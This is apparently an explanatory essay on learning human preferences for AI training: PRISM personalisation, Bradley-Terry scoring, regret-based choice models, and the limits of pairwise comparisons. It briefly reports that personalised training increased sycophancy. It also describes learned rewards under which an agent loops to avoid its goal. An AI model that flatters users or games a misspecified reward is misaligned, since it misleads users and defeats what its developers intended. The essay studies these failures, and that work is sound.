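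Each participant wrote a prompt, read four answers without knowing which version had produced them, and picked a favourite. The individually trained version won 31.8% of the time, the pooled version 28.5%, the ordinary model 22.0%, and the version with a written description 17.7%. After longer conversations, participants rated the individually trained version only 1.46 points higher than the pooled one on a 100-point scale. This agrees with the prediction results, where information about the individual improved a general model only a little.

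The poor result for written descriptions is only weak evidence against telling an AI model about its user in words. The experiment didn't isolate stated preferences, because some descriptions contained only facts such as age and employment, while others summarised the person's past ratings as well as their stated wishes. The models that received the descriptions were also fairly small and wrote the shortest answers, averaging 262 characters at the start compared with 355 for the trained versions. After adjusting for length, the researchers found that the written-description version was no longer significantly less likely than the ordinary model to be a person's favourite.

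Training also changed how the models behaved. Their first answers were 71 characters longer on average than those of the other two versions. Another AI model graded the conversations on four traits, each from 1 to 10.

| Trait | Change with training | Rating points per extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity: concrete, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
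| Relationship-seeking: acting as a friend instead of a tool | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Opinionatedness: taking clear positions | −0.11 | no significant effect |

The last column holds length constant, so people didn't like these traits only because they came with longer answers. Training amplified three traits that people rated highly, though an AI model's grades measure each of them imperfectly. Many users would ask for specificity. Later experiments examine whether people would endorse the sycophancy. The PRISM survey had no slider for sycophancy, so a developer who compared only stated priorities with ratings would not have noticed that training increased it.

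### Recognising an old statement

The returning participants also saw the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written in 2023, and 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that it still represented their preferences. In the meantime, daily use of AI among them had risen from 5% to 32%.

The 92% is the share of people who approved a description they knew they had written. It doesn't measure retest stability, because they didn't write a new description to compare with the old one. Few people would reject a request for honesty and politeness, whoever wrote it, and disagreeing would have meant admitting they had changed their minds. The researchers could have estimated how much this matters by also showing people a stranger's description. If 80% had agreed with that too, the 92% would be much weaker evidence that people's priorities were stable.

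When the researchers invited people to edit their descriptions, 46.8% did. Kirk and colleagues call the edits small, but they changed about 121 characters on average, or roughly 20 words, while the original descriptions averaged 40 words across all PRISM participants. Some edits corrected spelling or phrasing, while others added exceptions or replaced a rule. Because people started from their old text, the edited descriptions probably look more stable than new ones would have.

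Only about a third of the original participants came back, and they may have had more settled views about AI than the rest. So the result is compatible with stable preferences, but it doesn't give a clear estimate of how stable they were.

### Rating and ranking the same conversations

The same study provides a stricter comparison for behaviour that people had just seen. After talking to all four versions, participants ranked them and also rated each conversation from 0 to 100. The researchers turned the ratings into a second ranking and compared the two using Kendall's tau. Four versions make six pairs, so

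$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1, and random ones score 0 on average.

The average was 0.57. If there were no ties, this means the two rankings agreed on about 4.7 of six pairs, compared with three for random answers. The rankings had the same favourite in 68.8% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. Participants gave both answers in one sitting and were judging the same conversations, so neither the two-year gap nor a lack of experience could explain the disagreement. Close calls probably explain part of it. Two of the four versions had learned from the same pool of ratings, and people barely preferred one to the other.

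The researchers also recorded which version each participant wrote to first after reading the opening answers, and how much they wrote to each one. These signals identified the same favourite as people's explicit judgments in 30–39% of cases, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

What users do may not reveal their preferences more accurately than what they say. Somebody may write most to an assistant that keeps misunderstanding her. The folder user types more during run A than during run B because the assistant asks her fourteen questions in run A. A developer who counted her replies as interest would wrongly conclude that she liked being interrupted.

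### Stable statements and particular judgments

Kirk and colleagues also tried to predict individual judgments from what people had said about themselves. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, each participant's demographic details, description of ideal AI behaviour and statement of personal values, along with the participant's four conversations, and used it to predict the ranking. Its predictions identified the participant's favourite 40.1% of the time, far less often than the participant's own ratings did (68.8%).

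Some of the errors came from GPT-4o's bias towards whichever conversation came first. The researchers also didn't test it without the personal details, so some of its success may come from predicting what most people like. Even so, descriptions that nearly everyone still endorsed after two years left most of the uncertainty about people's favourite answers unresolved.

The reasons people gave in PRISM show the same pattern more precisely. Chen and colleagues randomly split each person's conversations in half and compared how important the person said each attribute was to their choices in the two halves. The correlations between halves ranged from 0.55 to 0.76. Some of this consistency comes from habits in using a slider, but correlations of 0.29 to 0.54 remained after the researchers removed the general level and spread of each person's scores. These reports were far more reproducible than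 the feature weights estimated from the same people's ratings, but they didn't improve predictions of which answers people would rate higher.

The comparison is somewhat biased against the ratings, because people reported their reasons directly, while the researchers had to infer the feature weights from a few noisy judgments. But it shows why a developer shouldn't choose a method only because people give the same answers when asked again, since abstract statements can be more stable than particular judgments and still be a worse guide to those judgments.

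## How pairwise choices are turned into a utility score

An assistant trained with RLHF learns from utility scores, so it can't learn anything about people's choices that the scores leave out. The usual way of calculating the scores, the Bradley–Terry model, makes strong assumptions about how people choose.

### From choices to scores

Suppose the folder user compares runs A and B many times. The model gives each run a positive number $w$, its strength, and assumes that she picks a run as often as its share of the two strengths:

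$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}.$$

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, she picks A 75% of the time. The odds of her picking A over B are therefore $w_A / w_B$. Taking logarithms turns this ratio into a difference, and the utility score is the logarithm of the strength, $u = \ln w$:

$$\ln \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = u_A - u_B, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

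Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

If a person picks A over B 73% of the time, the odds are 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the utility gap, which is the natural log of the odds, is about 1. If she also picks B over C 73% of the time, that gap is 1 too. The gap between A and C is then 2, so the model predicts she will pick A over C 88% of the time, even if she has never compared them.

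That prediction may be wrong. Under the model, 73% means that two runs are fairly close in value to her. But suppose she always prefers A to B and B to C, and clicks at random in 54% of comparisons because she isn't paying attention. She will pick A over B 73% of the time (46% plus half of 54%), and B over C equally often. She will also pick A over C only 73% of the time, because she is no more attentive for that pair, and no set of scores in the model can give 73% for all three pairs.

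Developers therefore look for the scores that make the observed choices as probable as possible. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times she picked run $i$ over run $j$, they minimise the loss

$$L(u) = -\sum_{i,j} n_{ij} \ln P(i \succ j).$$

Researchers can start from arbitrary scores and, after each choice, raise the winner's score and lower the loser's. The adjustment is larger when the choice was less expected. It is proportional to 0.12 if the model gave the winner an 88% chance, and to 0.88 if it gave the winner a 12% chance. The adjustments balance out when every run's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In RLHF, a neural network computes the scores from the answers, so each adjustment also changes the scores of similar answers.

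If the inattentive user compares each pair 100 times, A wins 146 comparisons, B wins 100 and C wins 54. The best-fitting scores are 0.68, 0 and −0.68. They reproduce those totals but predict the wrong win rate for every pair, with 66% for A over B and for B over C, and 80% for A over C.

The model also has no best-fitting gap between the scores of two options when someone always chooses the same one. If someone picks A over B ten times out of ten, a gap of 5 fits better than a gap of 4, a gap of 6 fits better still, and so on without limit. Developers have to stop the fitting early or penalise large scores, so the final gap partly reflects the settings they chose.

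### What a cycle does to the scores

Now suppose the user picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73% of the time. With 100 comparisons of each pair, each run wins 100 and loses 100. The best fit gives all three runs the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

Somebody who tossed a coin each time would get the same scores and the same average loss, about 0.69 per choice, so neither measure would distinguish them from the user. A developer would have to check the results for each pair to see that the user had clear preferences.

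### What a gap between scores leaves open

Choices determine only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions, so a high score doesn't mean a behaviour is acceptable. If a developer compared three runs that each destroyed a colleague's file, one of them would still have the highest score. The developer could include a reference option, such as leaving the folder untidied. A run that scored below it would be worse than doing nothing.

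The size of a gap is also ambiguous. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, note that multiplying all the scores by a constant has the same effect as changing how randomly people choose. Lang and colleagues' version of the formula multiplies the gap by $\beta$, which represents how closely a person's choices follow her preferences. The choices reveal only the product, so a gap of 2 with $\beta = 0.5$ predicts the same choices as a gap of 1 with $\beta = 1$. A small gap could therefore come from a weak preference, careless answers, or answers that vary from one occasion to the next.

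Random clicking can sometimes be detected if there are enough pairs, as in the example of three 73% results. But if inattention shrinks all of a person's utility gaps by the same factor, it can't be detected from their choices, so it is risky to compare gaps between people. A user with large gaps may care a great deal about how the assistant behaves, or she may just have read the options carefully.

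### Pooling people who disagree

Developers often fit one set of scores to everybody's choices. Suppose 60% of all the choices favour run A over run B. The fitted gap is

$$\ln \frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405.$$

If 60% of judgements favour run A over run B, everyone may waver and pick A 60% of the time, or 60% of people may firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. If each person judges the pair once, these two populations produce the same data. An assistant that always behaves like run A would suit the first population reasonably well, but it would give 40% of the second population behaviour they firmly reject.

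Asking everyone the same question twice would tell the two populations apart. In the divided one, everyone would repeat their first answer, while in the wavering one only 52% would ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$).

Pooling users' choices can even score one run above another that most users prefer. Suppose 60% of users rank the runs B, C, A from best to worst because they want the job done quickly, and 40% rank them C, A, B because they don't want an assistant to delete anything without being asked. Everyone compares all three pairs and answers consistently. B beats both C and A by 60% to 40%, and C beats A every time. For every 100 users, C wins 140 comparisons, B wins 120 and A wins 40.

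The best-fitting scores put C about 0.31 above B and A about 1.24 below B. The model therefore predicts that 58% of users will choose C over B, but 60% actually choose B over C. C comes out ahead only because the developer included run A in the comparisons. Without A, B would lead by 0.405, even though users' preferences would be the same. Some people would still call C the better result, because it is everyone's first or second choice.

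### Scoring behaviour that takes many steps

An assistant that tidies a folder takes many steps, and training it is easier if each step has a score of its own. Christiano and colleagues gave every step in a clip a reward $r_t$ and treated a choice between two clips as a comparison of their totals:

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}, \qquad R = \sum_t r_t.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with totals in place of single scores. Fitting it means dividing the credit for one choice among all the steps in both clips. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) points out that a single comparison of two robot trajectories carries very little information. A choice between two options provides at most one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

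Knox and colleagues argue that people don't judge clips by adding up the reward in them. In their example, two clips show a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the scrape lowers the second clip's total and the crash in the first hasn't happened yet. But most viewers would probably prefer the driving in the second.

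The researchers propose that people compare the clips' regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have predictable results, this is

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \left[ R + V(\text{end}) \right],$$

where $V$ is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given situation. The clip of the speeding car has high regret because it starts somewhere safe and ends just before a crash. When luck is involved, the researchers remove its effect, so buying a lottery ticket with poor odds counts as a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

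If people judge by regret but the developer assumes they compare totals, the developer can mispredict their choices. For example, a delivery van loses 1 point per move until it reaches a depot. In one clip it makes two moves towards the depot, and in the other it makes two moves away. Both totals are −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that viewers will be evenly split. But the van in the second clip has wasted two moves and needs two more to undo them, so its regret is 4. If viewers choose by regret, they will pick the first clip 98% of the time.

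To explain these choices as a comparison of totals, the developer has to conclude that a move towards the depot earns 2 points more than a move away, when both actually earn −1. Rewards of 0 for a move towards the depot and −2 for a move away would fit the choices. With these rewards, the van would still drive to the depot on an open road. But suppose a barrier blocks the road, and the van has to turn back to reach a detour. With the learned rewards, pushing against the barrier earns 0 and each move back earns −2, so the van stays where it is. With the true rewards, every push earns −1 and the detour is better.

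Rewards of 1.5 and −0.5 would fit the choices equally well, because both clips have the same number of moves. With these rewards, the van gains a point each time it goes back one move and forward again, so it scores highest by never arriving. Knox and colleagues describe a simpler version of this problem, in which changing the reward per move from −1 to +1 doesn't affect any choice between clips of equal length but makes the agent avoid its goal. A folder assistant with this fault might keep rechecking the folder after it had finished.

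### Which model describes people better

Knox and colleagues tested both models on 50 people's choices in a delivery game. Participants learned how much money each event was worth, such as $50 for reaching the destination and −$50 for hitting a sheep, and practised driving the van. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed the data of people who had misunderstood the task, which left 1,812 choices.

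The average loss was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the summed-reward model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically gave people's actual answers a probability of about 57%, and the summed-reward model about 54%. The regret model described the answers better, but neither model predicted them well.

The researchers also trained agents on the choices. With a lot of data, both models produced agents that drove nearly as well as possible, and with less, the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected extra pairs specifically to improve the summed-reward model's results, and without those pairs its agent did worse than one that moved at random.

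The summed-reward model has nevertheless worked well in many applications. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. When people choose by regret, the number the model learns for each step measures how far that step falls short of the best one available. An agent that treats these numbers as rewards will still behave correctly if the best step in every situation scores exactly zero.

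Errors in fitting can break that condition. The researchers compared agents that treated the learned numbers as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring step each time. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could explain which agent did better by checking whether going round in a circle earned a positive total, as it does for the van that never arrives. They still advise against relying on the misreading, because they don't know what determines whether that total is positive.

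The 2023 paper also applies this to chatbots. Raters usually compare single replies, and developers train the model as if the conversation ended there. This is hard to justify if rewards are supposed to add up over a conversation. It makes sense if a score measures how a reply compares with the best reply available at that point, because that score already accounts for where the reply leaves the conversation. The training procedure is the same under both interpretations, but a high score means something different.

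### Changing people's choices to fit the model

Developers could try to make people's choices fit the model instead of looking for a model that fits people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of doing this with a version of the delivery game. They showed people each clip's total reward or regret, taught them to calculate one of the two, or changed the question they were asked.

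| What the researchers changed | People per group | Closer fit to summed reward? | Closer fit to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure beside each clip | 39–43 | yes | yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | yes | yes |
| Taught people, then tested them in a different game | 10 | yes | no |
| Reworded the question | 9 | yes, slightly | not significantly |

"Yes" means that people's choices fitted the model significantly better than a control group's did. The tests treated each choice as separate evidence, but most of the experiments had only nine or ten people per group, so the results are probably less certain than the tests suggest.

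Displaying the figures isn't practical for real assistants, because developers would already need to know the rewards they were trying to learn, but rewording the question is easy. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?".

But the effects of wording are hard to predict. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the van to random places, the question about decision-making had no significant effect. A different question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", brought choices significantly closer to the regret model, although the researchers had designed it to encourage people to judge by something else.

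Choices that fitted the model better usually led to better learned rewards. The exception was people who had learned to calculate summed reward. Their choices fitted the summed-reward model well, but agents trained on them did worse than agents trained on the control group's choices. The researchers think this happened because the model cannot recover some rewards from choices, even when people's choices follow it closely.

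Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences. That is plausible in the game, where a coin is worth one point however the researchers phrase the question. But nobody has told the folder user how many points to deduct for a confirmation or a lost file, and she may be working that out as she answers. A question about decision-making could lead her to give more weight to caution, while a question about immediate outcomes could draw her attention to the time saved.

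A more specific question can still be better, because "Which do you prefer?" is vague. One user may judge the result while another judges the assistant's decisions. If run B deleted files without checking and happened to lose nothing, the user could reasonably say that its outcome was better and its decisions were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of answers, since each contains information the other lacks.

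Once a developer has trained people to choose by a formula, the fact that their choices fit it closely is no longer evidence that it describes what they want. Their answers may become more consistent only because they are applying a rule, as Christiano and colleagues' contractors were. A blind trial of two assistants, one trained on answers to each version of the question, could show whether the rule has distorted their preferences.

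### One score for several criteria

Even a well-fitted score reduces everything a person noticed about a behaviour to one number. In *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) showed about 50 people animations of simulated self-driving cars and asked them to compare five driving programs. For each pair, participants said which program they would choose to take them to their destination, and which did better on each of five criteria.

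A program designed to drive cautiously beat each of the other four overall. The table compares it with one designed to drive slowly in the right-hand lane and one designed to drive as fast as possible in the left-hand lane.

| Share who favoured the cautious program | Against the slow program | Against the fast program |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 75% | 70% |
| Quicker | 75% | 11% |
| Less aggressive | 55% | 70% |
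| More predictable | 50% | 70% |
| More conservative | 55% | 68% |
| Lower risk of collision | 59% | 68% |

In the Bradley–Terry model, the overall results correspond to utility gaps of 1.10 and 0.85, so the cautious program appears to have a similar advantage over both rivals. But its clearest advantage over the slow program was speed, while it beat the fast program despite being slower. A developer with only the overall scores wouldn't know which quality to preserve when changing the program, or which passengers might prefer a different one.

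The researchers then set minimum standards for all five criteria, plus a requirement for aggressiveness and collision risk together, and calculated which mixture of programs would come closest to meeting them. One mixture used an opportunistic program, designed to get ahead of other cars, 65% of the time and the cautious program 31% of the time. It picked a program at random every 18 time steps.

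If a mixture were worth the average of its parts, it could never be worth more than its best part. Averaging the earlier overall results predicts that about 42% of people would choose this mixture over the cautious program, but 66% of a second group of 41 people did. The cautious program had also come first in all nine ways the researchers averaged the five criteria, including one that used participants' own importance ratings. Those ratings were nearly equal, so they gave little indication of which trade-offs people would accept.

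The result is suggestive but not conclusive. The p-value was 0.03, but the researchers tested two mixtures, and the other lost to the cautious program by 71% to 29%. Correcting for two tests would raise the p-value to about 0.06. The mixture also switched programs during a drive, so people saw a car that was sometimes cautious and sometimes assertive. They may have liked that combination for reasons unrelated to averaging.

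The comparisons on single criteria didn't always fit a single ranking either. Majorities judged the mixture more conservative than the cautious program (71%), the cautious program more conservative than the opportunistic one (59%), and the opportunistic one more conservative than the mixture (61%). Scores fitted to these three results would be nearly equal and would reproduce only the first majority. The cycle could be due to chance or to differences between the two groups of participants.

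Keeping a separate score for each criterion preserves more of what people said, but someone has to decide how to combine the scores. In this study, the researchers decided this when they set the minimum standards, before collecting any choices. They tried two sets of standards, and one produced a mixture that beat the cautious program while the other produced a mixture that lost to it.

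## What a choice between two shown behaviours cannot express

Keeping a separate score for each criterion can't recover information that people's choices never contained. Suppose the folder user is happy for the assistant to check with her up to three times a day and wants it to use its own judgment after that. The developer shows her two versions of the same deletion, one where the assistant asks first and one where it just deletes the file. Her choice should depend on how often the assistant has already interrupted her that day, but the pair doesn't show that.

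Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model this problem mathematically. They study the rule an automated system follows across all the cases it handles, and assume that a person judges the rule by several weighted priorities. Some priorities, such as saving the larger group in a trolley problem, apply to one case at a time. Others, which Flanigan and Si call inseparable, depend on what the rule does in other cases, such as treating people equally or sharing benefits fairly.

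### Why more pairs don't reveal the limit

To work out what a priority implies for one case, the model changes the system's behaviour in that case and leaves the rest of the rule alone. Let $u(F)$ be how well a rule $F$ satisfies the priority, and let $F_{x \to y}$ be the same rule with its behaviour in case $x$ set to $y$. The priority then favours $y$ over $y'$ by

$$\Delta^F = u(F_{x \to y}) - u(F_{x \to y'}).$$

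If the priority concerns one case at a time, this number is the same whatever the rule does elsewhere. For the limit on interruptions, the number depends on what the rule does in other cases. Suppose six deletions come up each day, and the user takes off one point for every question above or below three. (Too few questions means the assistant deleted something she had time to check.) If the assistant asks about two or fewer of the other five deletions, asking about this one gains a point. If it asks about three or more, asking about this one loses a point.

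The assistant can handle the other five deletions in $2^5 = 32$ ways, asking or not asking before each one. In 16 of them it asks at most twice ($1 + 5 + 10$), and in the other 16 it asks at least three times. A user who doesn't know how the assistant handles the other deletions has equally strong reasons for both answers.

Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority balances like this in every pair, a developer can't detect it from choices about single cases, however many pairs the developer collects. Apart from the amount of randomness, the choices look like those of somebody without the priority. Weaker priorities then determine the choices. If questions also irritate the user very slightly, she will tend to pick the version without the question in every pair, and the developer will build an assistant that never asks. That assistant is three points short of what she wants, which is as bad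 as asking all six times.

In one example, there are two goods and two recipients, one of whom is a relative of the person being asked. The person gives equal sharing a weight of 90% and helping the relative 10%. Giving each recipient one good scores 0.95 out of 1, while giving the relative both scores only 0.10. But equal sharing cancels out in every pair, so a standard learning method would give both goods to the relative.

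Reasons seldom balance exactly, but an imbalance can mislead the developer just as badly. Suppose there are seven deletions a day and the developer shows the user one of them. The assistant could handle the other six in 64 ways, and in 42 of those it asks at least three times. A user who gives all 64 equal weight will lean towards not asking, whichever deletion she is shown. Her choices could be stable on a retest and fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, and the developer would still wrongly conclude that she never wants to be asked.

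In the model, people give equal weight to every way the system might behave elsewhere. Flanigan and Si didn't test this assumption on anyone, and it seems unlikely to hold. A real user would probably imagine a typical day, or remember what the assistant did yesterday, and answer based on that. The developer would then have the user's answer without knowing which day the user had in mind.

For interruptions, the developer could fix this by adding a line to the pair, such as "The assistant has already asked twice today." The user could also compare recordings of two whole days, one with three interruptions and one with fourteen. That would take her much longer, and a reward model still couldn't learn the limit if it gave every question the same score, because the third question should raise the day's total score and the fourth should lower it.

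Longer recordings help less when a preference concerns many people or many months. Suppose the user wants the assistant to be as careful with an intern's files as with the director's. She can state this in a sentence, but her judgment of how it handles one of the intern's files wouldn't express it. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities in words and then using comparisons to work out how much weight each one should get.

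### Being torn and not caring

A forced choice can also hide the fact that somebody couldn't decide. Flanigan and Si's model keeps the reasons for each option separate. The weighted reasons for the first option add up to $s^{+}$, and those for the second add up to $s^{-}$. The model then uses both their sum and their difference:

$$r = s^{+} + s^{-}, \qquad \kappa = s^{+} - s^{-}.$$

If the sum $r$ is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If $r$ is large enough but the difference $\kappa$ is a small fraction of $r$, the person is in conflict. Otherwise, she has a clear preference.

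Suppose a user has reasons worth 0.5 to choose run A, which would protect a colleague's file, and reasons worth 0.4 to choose run B, which would save her an afternoon. In another pair, the runs differ only in the layout of the final report, and she has reasons worth 0.1 for one layout and none for the other. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference in the strength of her reasons, which is 0.1 in both pairs. At the noise level in Flanigan and Si's simulations, it therefore gives the same probability for both, about 73%, that she chooses the run she has stronger reasons for. In their model, with both thresholds at 0.25, she is torn over the first pair and indifferent about the second. An assistant could reasonably pick either layout itself, but there is a much stronger case for asking her about the file.

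Flanigan and Si simulated undecided people who have to choose anyway. Each simulated person compared candidates who differed on five features. Flanigan and Si then learned a rule from these choices, assuming that the choices followed the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows how much worse the rule's choices were than the best option, as a share of the gap between the best and worst options.

| How the simulated person chose when undecided | Average loss | Largest loss in a single case |
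|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important priority that clearly favoured one option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picked the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Forcing people to choose would do little harm if a developer only wants the system to choose well on average. It would do more harm if a single bad decision matters, as it does with kidneys, or if the developer treats the learned weights as a description of what people care about. The errors in those weights were 14–24% of the largest possible error. For example, people who followed their most important priority when torn appeared to care about it even more than they did.

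### Adding an "undecided" button

Letting people say they are undecided avoids these distortions and can tell the developer more than a choice would. Suppose the user can't decide between a run with four confirmations and one that takes two minutes longer. If she is torn and not just bored by the question, four confirmations must bother her about as much as two extra minutes of waiting. If she had picked one, the developer would know only which run she disliked more.

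In the simulations, a learner that used "undecided" answers usually needed far fewer questions. With both thresholds at 0.4, its average loss after 25 questions was 0.03%, compared with 1.8% when the learner discarded undecided answers and 1.2% with forced choices, even though the simulated people resolved their indecision exactly as the learner expected. Forced choices worked better only when people were undecided about a very large share of the pairs. Learning was hardly faster with separate buttons for "torn" and "don't care" than with a single button, but the distinction may help a developer decide when the assistant should ask.

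These gains depend on people reporting their indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real users might press the button to avoid thinking. The learner also chose its own questions, and undecided answers might be less useful if the questions were random. People do seem willing to use such a button, though. Flanigan and Si cite a 2021 experiment by McElfresh and colleagues in which people choosing between kidney patients often said they were undecided when given that option.

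Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell". Bıyık proposes having people compare robot movements on a scale, as a more expressive alternative to picking one of two. A scale with a midpoint would let people say that two movements are about equally good, but someone who was torn and someone who didn't care might both choose the middle.

### People explaining their choices aloud

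In the kidney retests, people often wavered when the choice was close. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public to learn how people reach such decisions. Participants said which facts about a patient should matter, then talked through three choices between patients. The first pair was tailored to each participant, and the other two came from the contested pairs in the earlier study.

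In one pair, patient A had a dependent and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependents and would gain 20. One participant called the decision really difficult and chose B for the extra years "in a spot of indecisiveness". Another chose A and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A dataset of choices would record one vote for each patient and leave out both participants' doubts.

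Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a factor mattered while reasoning about it. One had said that a patient's weekly working hours should be irrelevant, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Two reconsidered the importance of dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons. Six participants expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some wanted more information, which they said could change their answers. The interviews don't show whether the revised views lasted, and being asked to justify an opinion may itself have changed it.

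Flanigan and Si searched the same transcripts for signs of indecision, partly using a language model. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in eight interviews they found signs in two or more of the three choices. The figure of 18 probably overstates how many people were really torn, because the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common when people think aloud. People in the earlier study had also found two of the three pairs hard.

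Three participants worried instead that they might be biased, for instance because being parents made them favour patients with children, and they imagined that an AI system could be more objective. A system trained on their choices would learn the bias they wanted it to avoid. They could show which patient they would choose, but not that they didn't want the system to copy that choice.

### Behaviour that developers can't show

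A developer could show someone the behaviour in all these examples. But the folder user may also have views about what the assistant should do if the shared drive starts to fail halfway through a job, or if it finds a letter in the folder about her own dismissal. A drive failure during a job is too rare to wait for and too harmful to cause on purpose, and any assistant may never have found such a letter. A developer can still describe both situations to her and ask what the assistant should do.

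Economists often use this approach for attitudes to risk, where showing people the behaviour would mean exposing them to losses. In a multiple price list, a person chooses repeatedly between a safe gamble and a risky one, and the risky gamble gets better with each line. Holt and Laury's list had ten lines. The safe gamble paid $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky one $3.85 or $0.10. On each line, both gambles had the same chance of paying the higher amount.

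| Chance of the higher amount | Average payoff, safe gamble | Average payoff, risky gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.64 | $0.48 |
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 |
| 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 |
| 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

Somebody who cared only about the average payoff would switch to the risky gamble at 50%. If she waits until 70%, she has turned down an extra 51 cents on average at 60% but accepted an extra 85 cents at 70%, so the extra average payoff she needs to take the risk is somewhere between the two. In Holt and Laury's experiments, 56–81% of people were averse to risk, depending on the condition, and 6–15% sought it.

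Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest how an AI travel planner might use such a list. An itinerary with a long layover has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16. One with a short layover has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both average 15.2 hours, so a traveller who picks the long layover is avoiding risk. The planner can then adjust the odds until she switches. To learn the same thing from observed behaviour, the planner would have to let her miss some flights.

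Price lists take effort to complete, and the order and range of the lines can affect where people switch. Results also differ between methods. People appear much more averse to risk when they set a price for selling a lottery ticket than when they set one for buying it. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a review by Holt and Laury which found that even the ranking of people from most to least cautious changed with the method, so a developer can't correct for the difference by adjusting everybody's results by the same amount. The same person can also be more cautious about some things than others. In the German survey on willingness to take risks, people's answers for areas such as driving, health and money had correlations of about 0.5. A user's choices between lotteries may therefore be a poor guide to how much risk she would accept with her colleagues' files.

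### Questions that nobody has considered before

Some questions are about situations so new that people have no ready answer, such as whether Neanderthals should have human rights if somebody discovered a living tribe of them. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives this example in his blog post *One-step hypothetical preferences*, and distinguishes such questions from ordinary ones, whose answers people already have in mind. A one-step hypothetical preference is the judgment a person would make when first faced with such a problem, after a short prompt such as a question from a friend.

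Armstrong wants the prompt to be short because a long discussion would give an AI system more chances to change the person's values while trying to learn them. For the same reason, he wants the person to react before any other prompts have influenced them. Nobody could ask a person every possible question under these conditions, so the AI system would have to estimate most of the answers.

He expects these answers to contradict one another more often than answers to ordinary questions do, depending on how and when the question is asked. He also thinks the contradictions would follow patterns that contain information about the person. The post gives no data for either prediction. A reader of the post also warned that people might answer at random and later find reasons to believe what they had said.

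A developer should not necessarily want people's first reactions, either. In the kidney interviews, some people revised their views within minutes, after thinking of considerations they had missed. A shorter prompt leaves less room for manipulation but also gives people less time to think.

### Showing people behaviour that never happened

People can sometimes watch examples of behaviour that is too dangerous to try, instead of having to imagine it. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) generate such examples. They call the behaviour hypothetical because no agent has carried it out. People still see it, so the method combines the safety of a hypothetical question with some of the detail of an observed pair.

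The method first trains a model of the environment on random exploration, so that it can predict what each action would lead to. The method uses these predictions to compose sequences of behaviour without acting in the real environment. A person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the labels train a reward model. The process repeats with new sequences until the reward model stops changing much.

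Each round produces four sequences, chosen for different reasons:

- one on which several copies of the reward model disagree most, so that the label is likely to change their predictions;
- one that the reward model rates very highly, in case it has mistaken bad behaviour for good;
- one that it rates very poorly, to collect examples of danger that would be rare in ordinary use;
- one that differs as much as possible from everything the person has already labelled.

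If the method only looked for informative sequences, it might produce scenes that people couldn't understand. It therefore looks for the sequence $\tau$ that maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ measures how useful the sequence is for one of the four purposes and $p$ is how likely it is according to the model of the environment. A large $\lambda$ keeps the sequences realistic but may leave out the unusual cases that the developer most wants to ask about.

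Reddy and colleagues tested the method on tasks including navigation and a car-racing game. In the navigation task, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the finished agent never entered one. With earlier methods, the reward model didn't learn to recognise any unsafe states, and the agents failed 75% of the time. But the users were simulated and always knew which states were unsafe. The experiments show that the method generates useful questions, but they didn't test how well people can answer them. Reddy and colleagues collected labels instead of comparisons, although they say comparisons would also work in principle.

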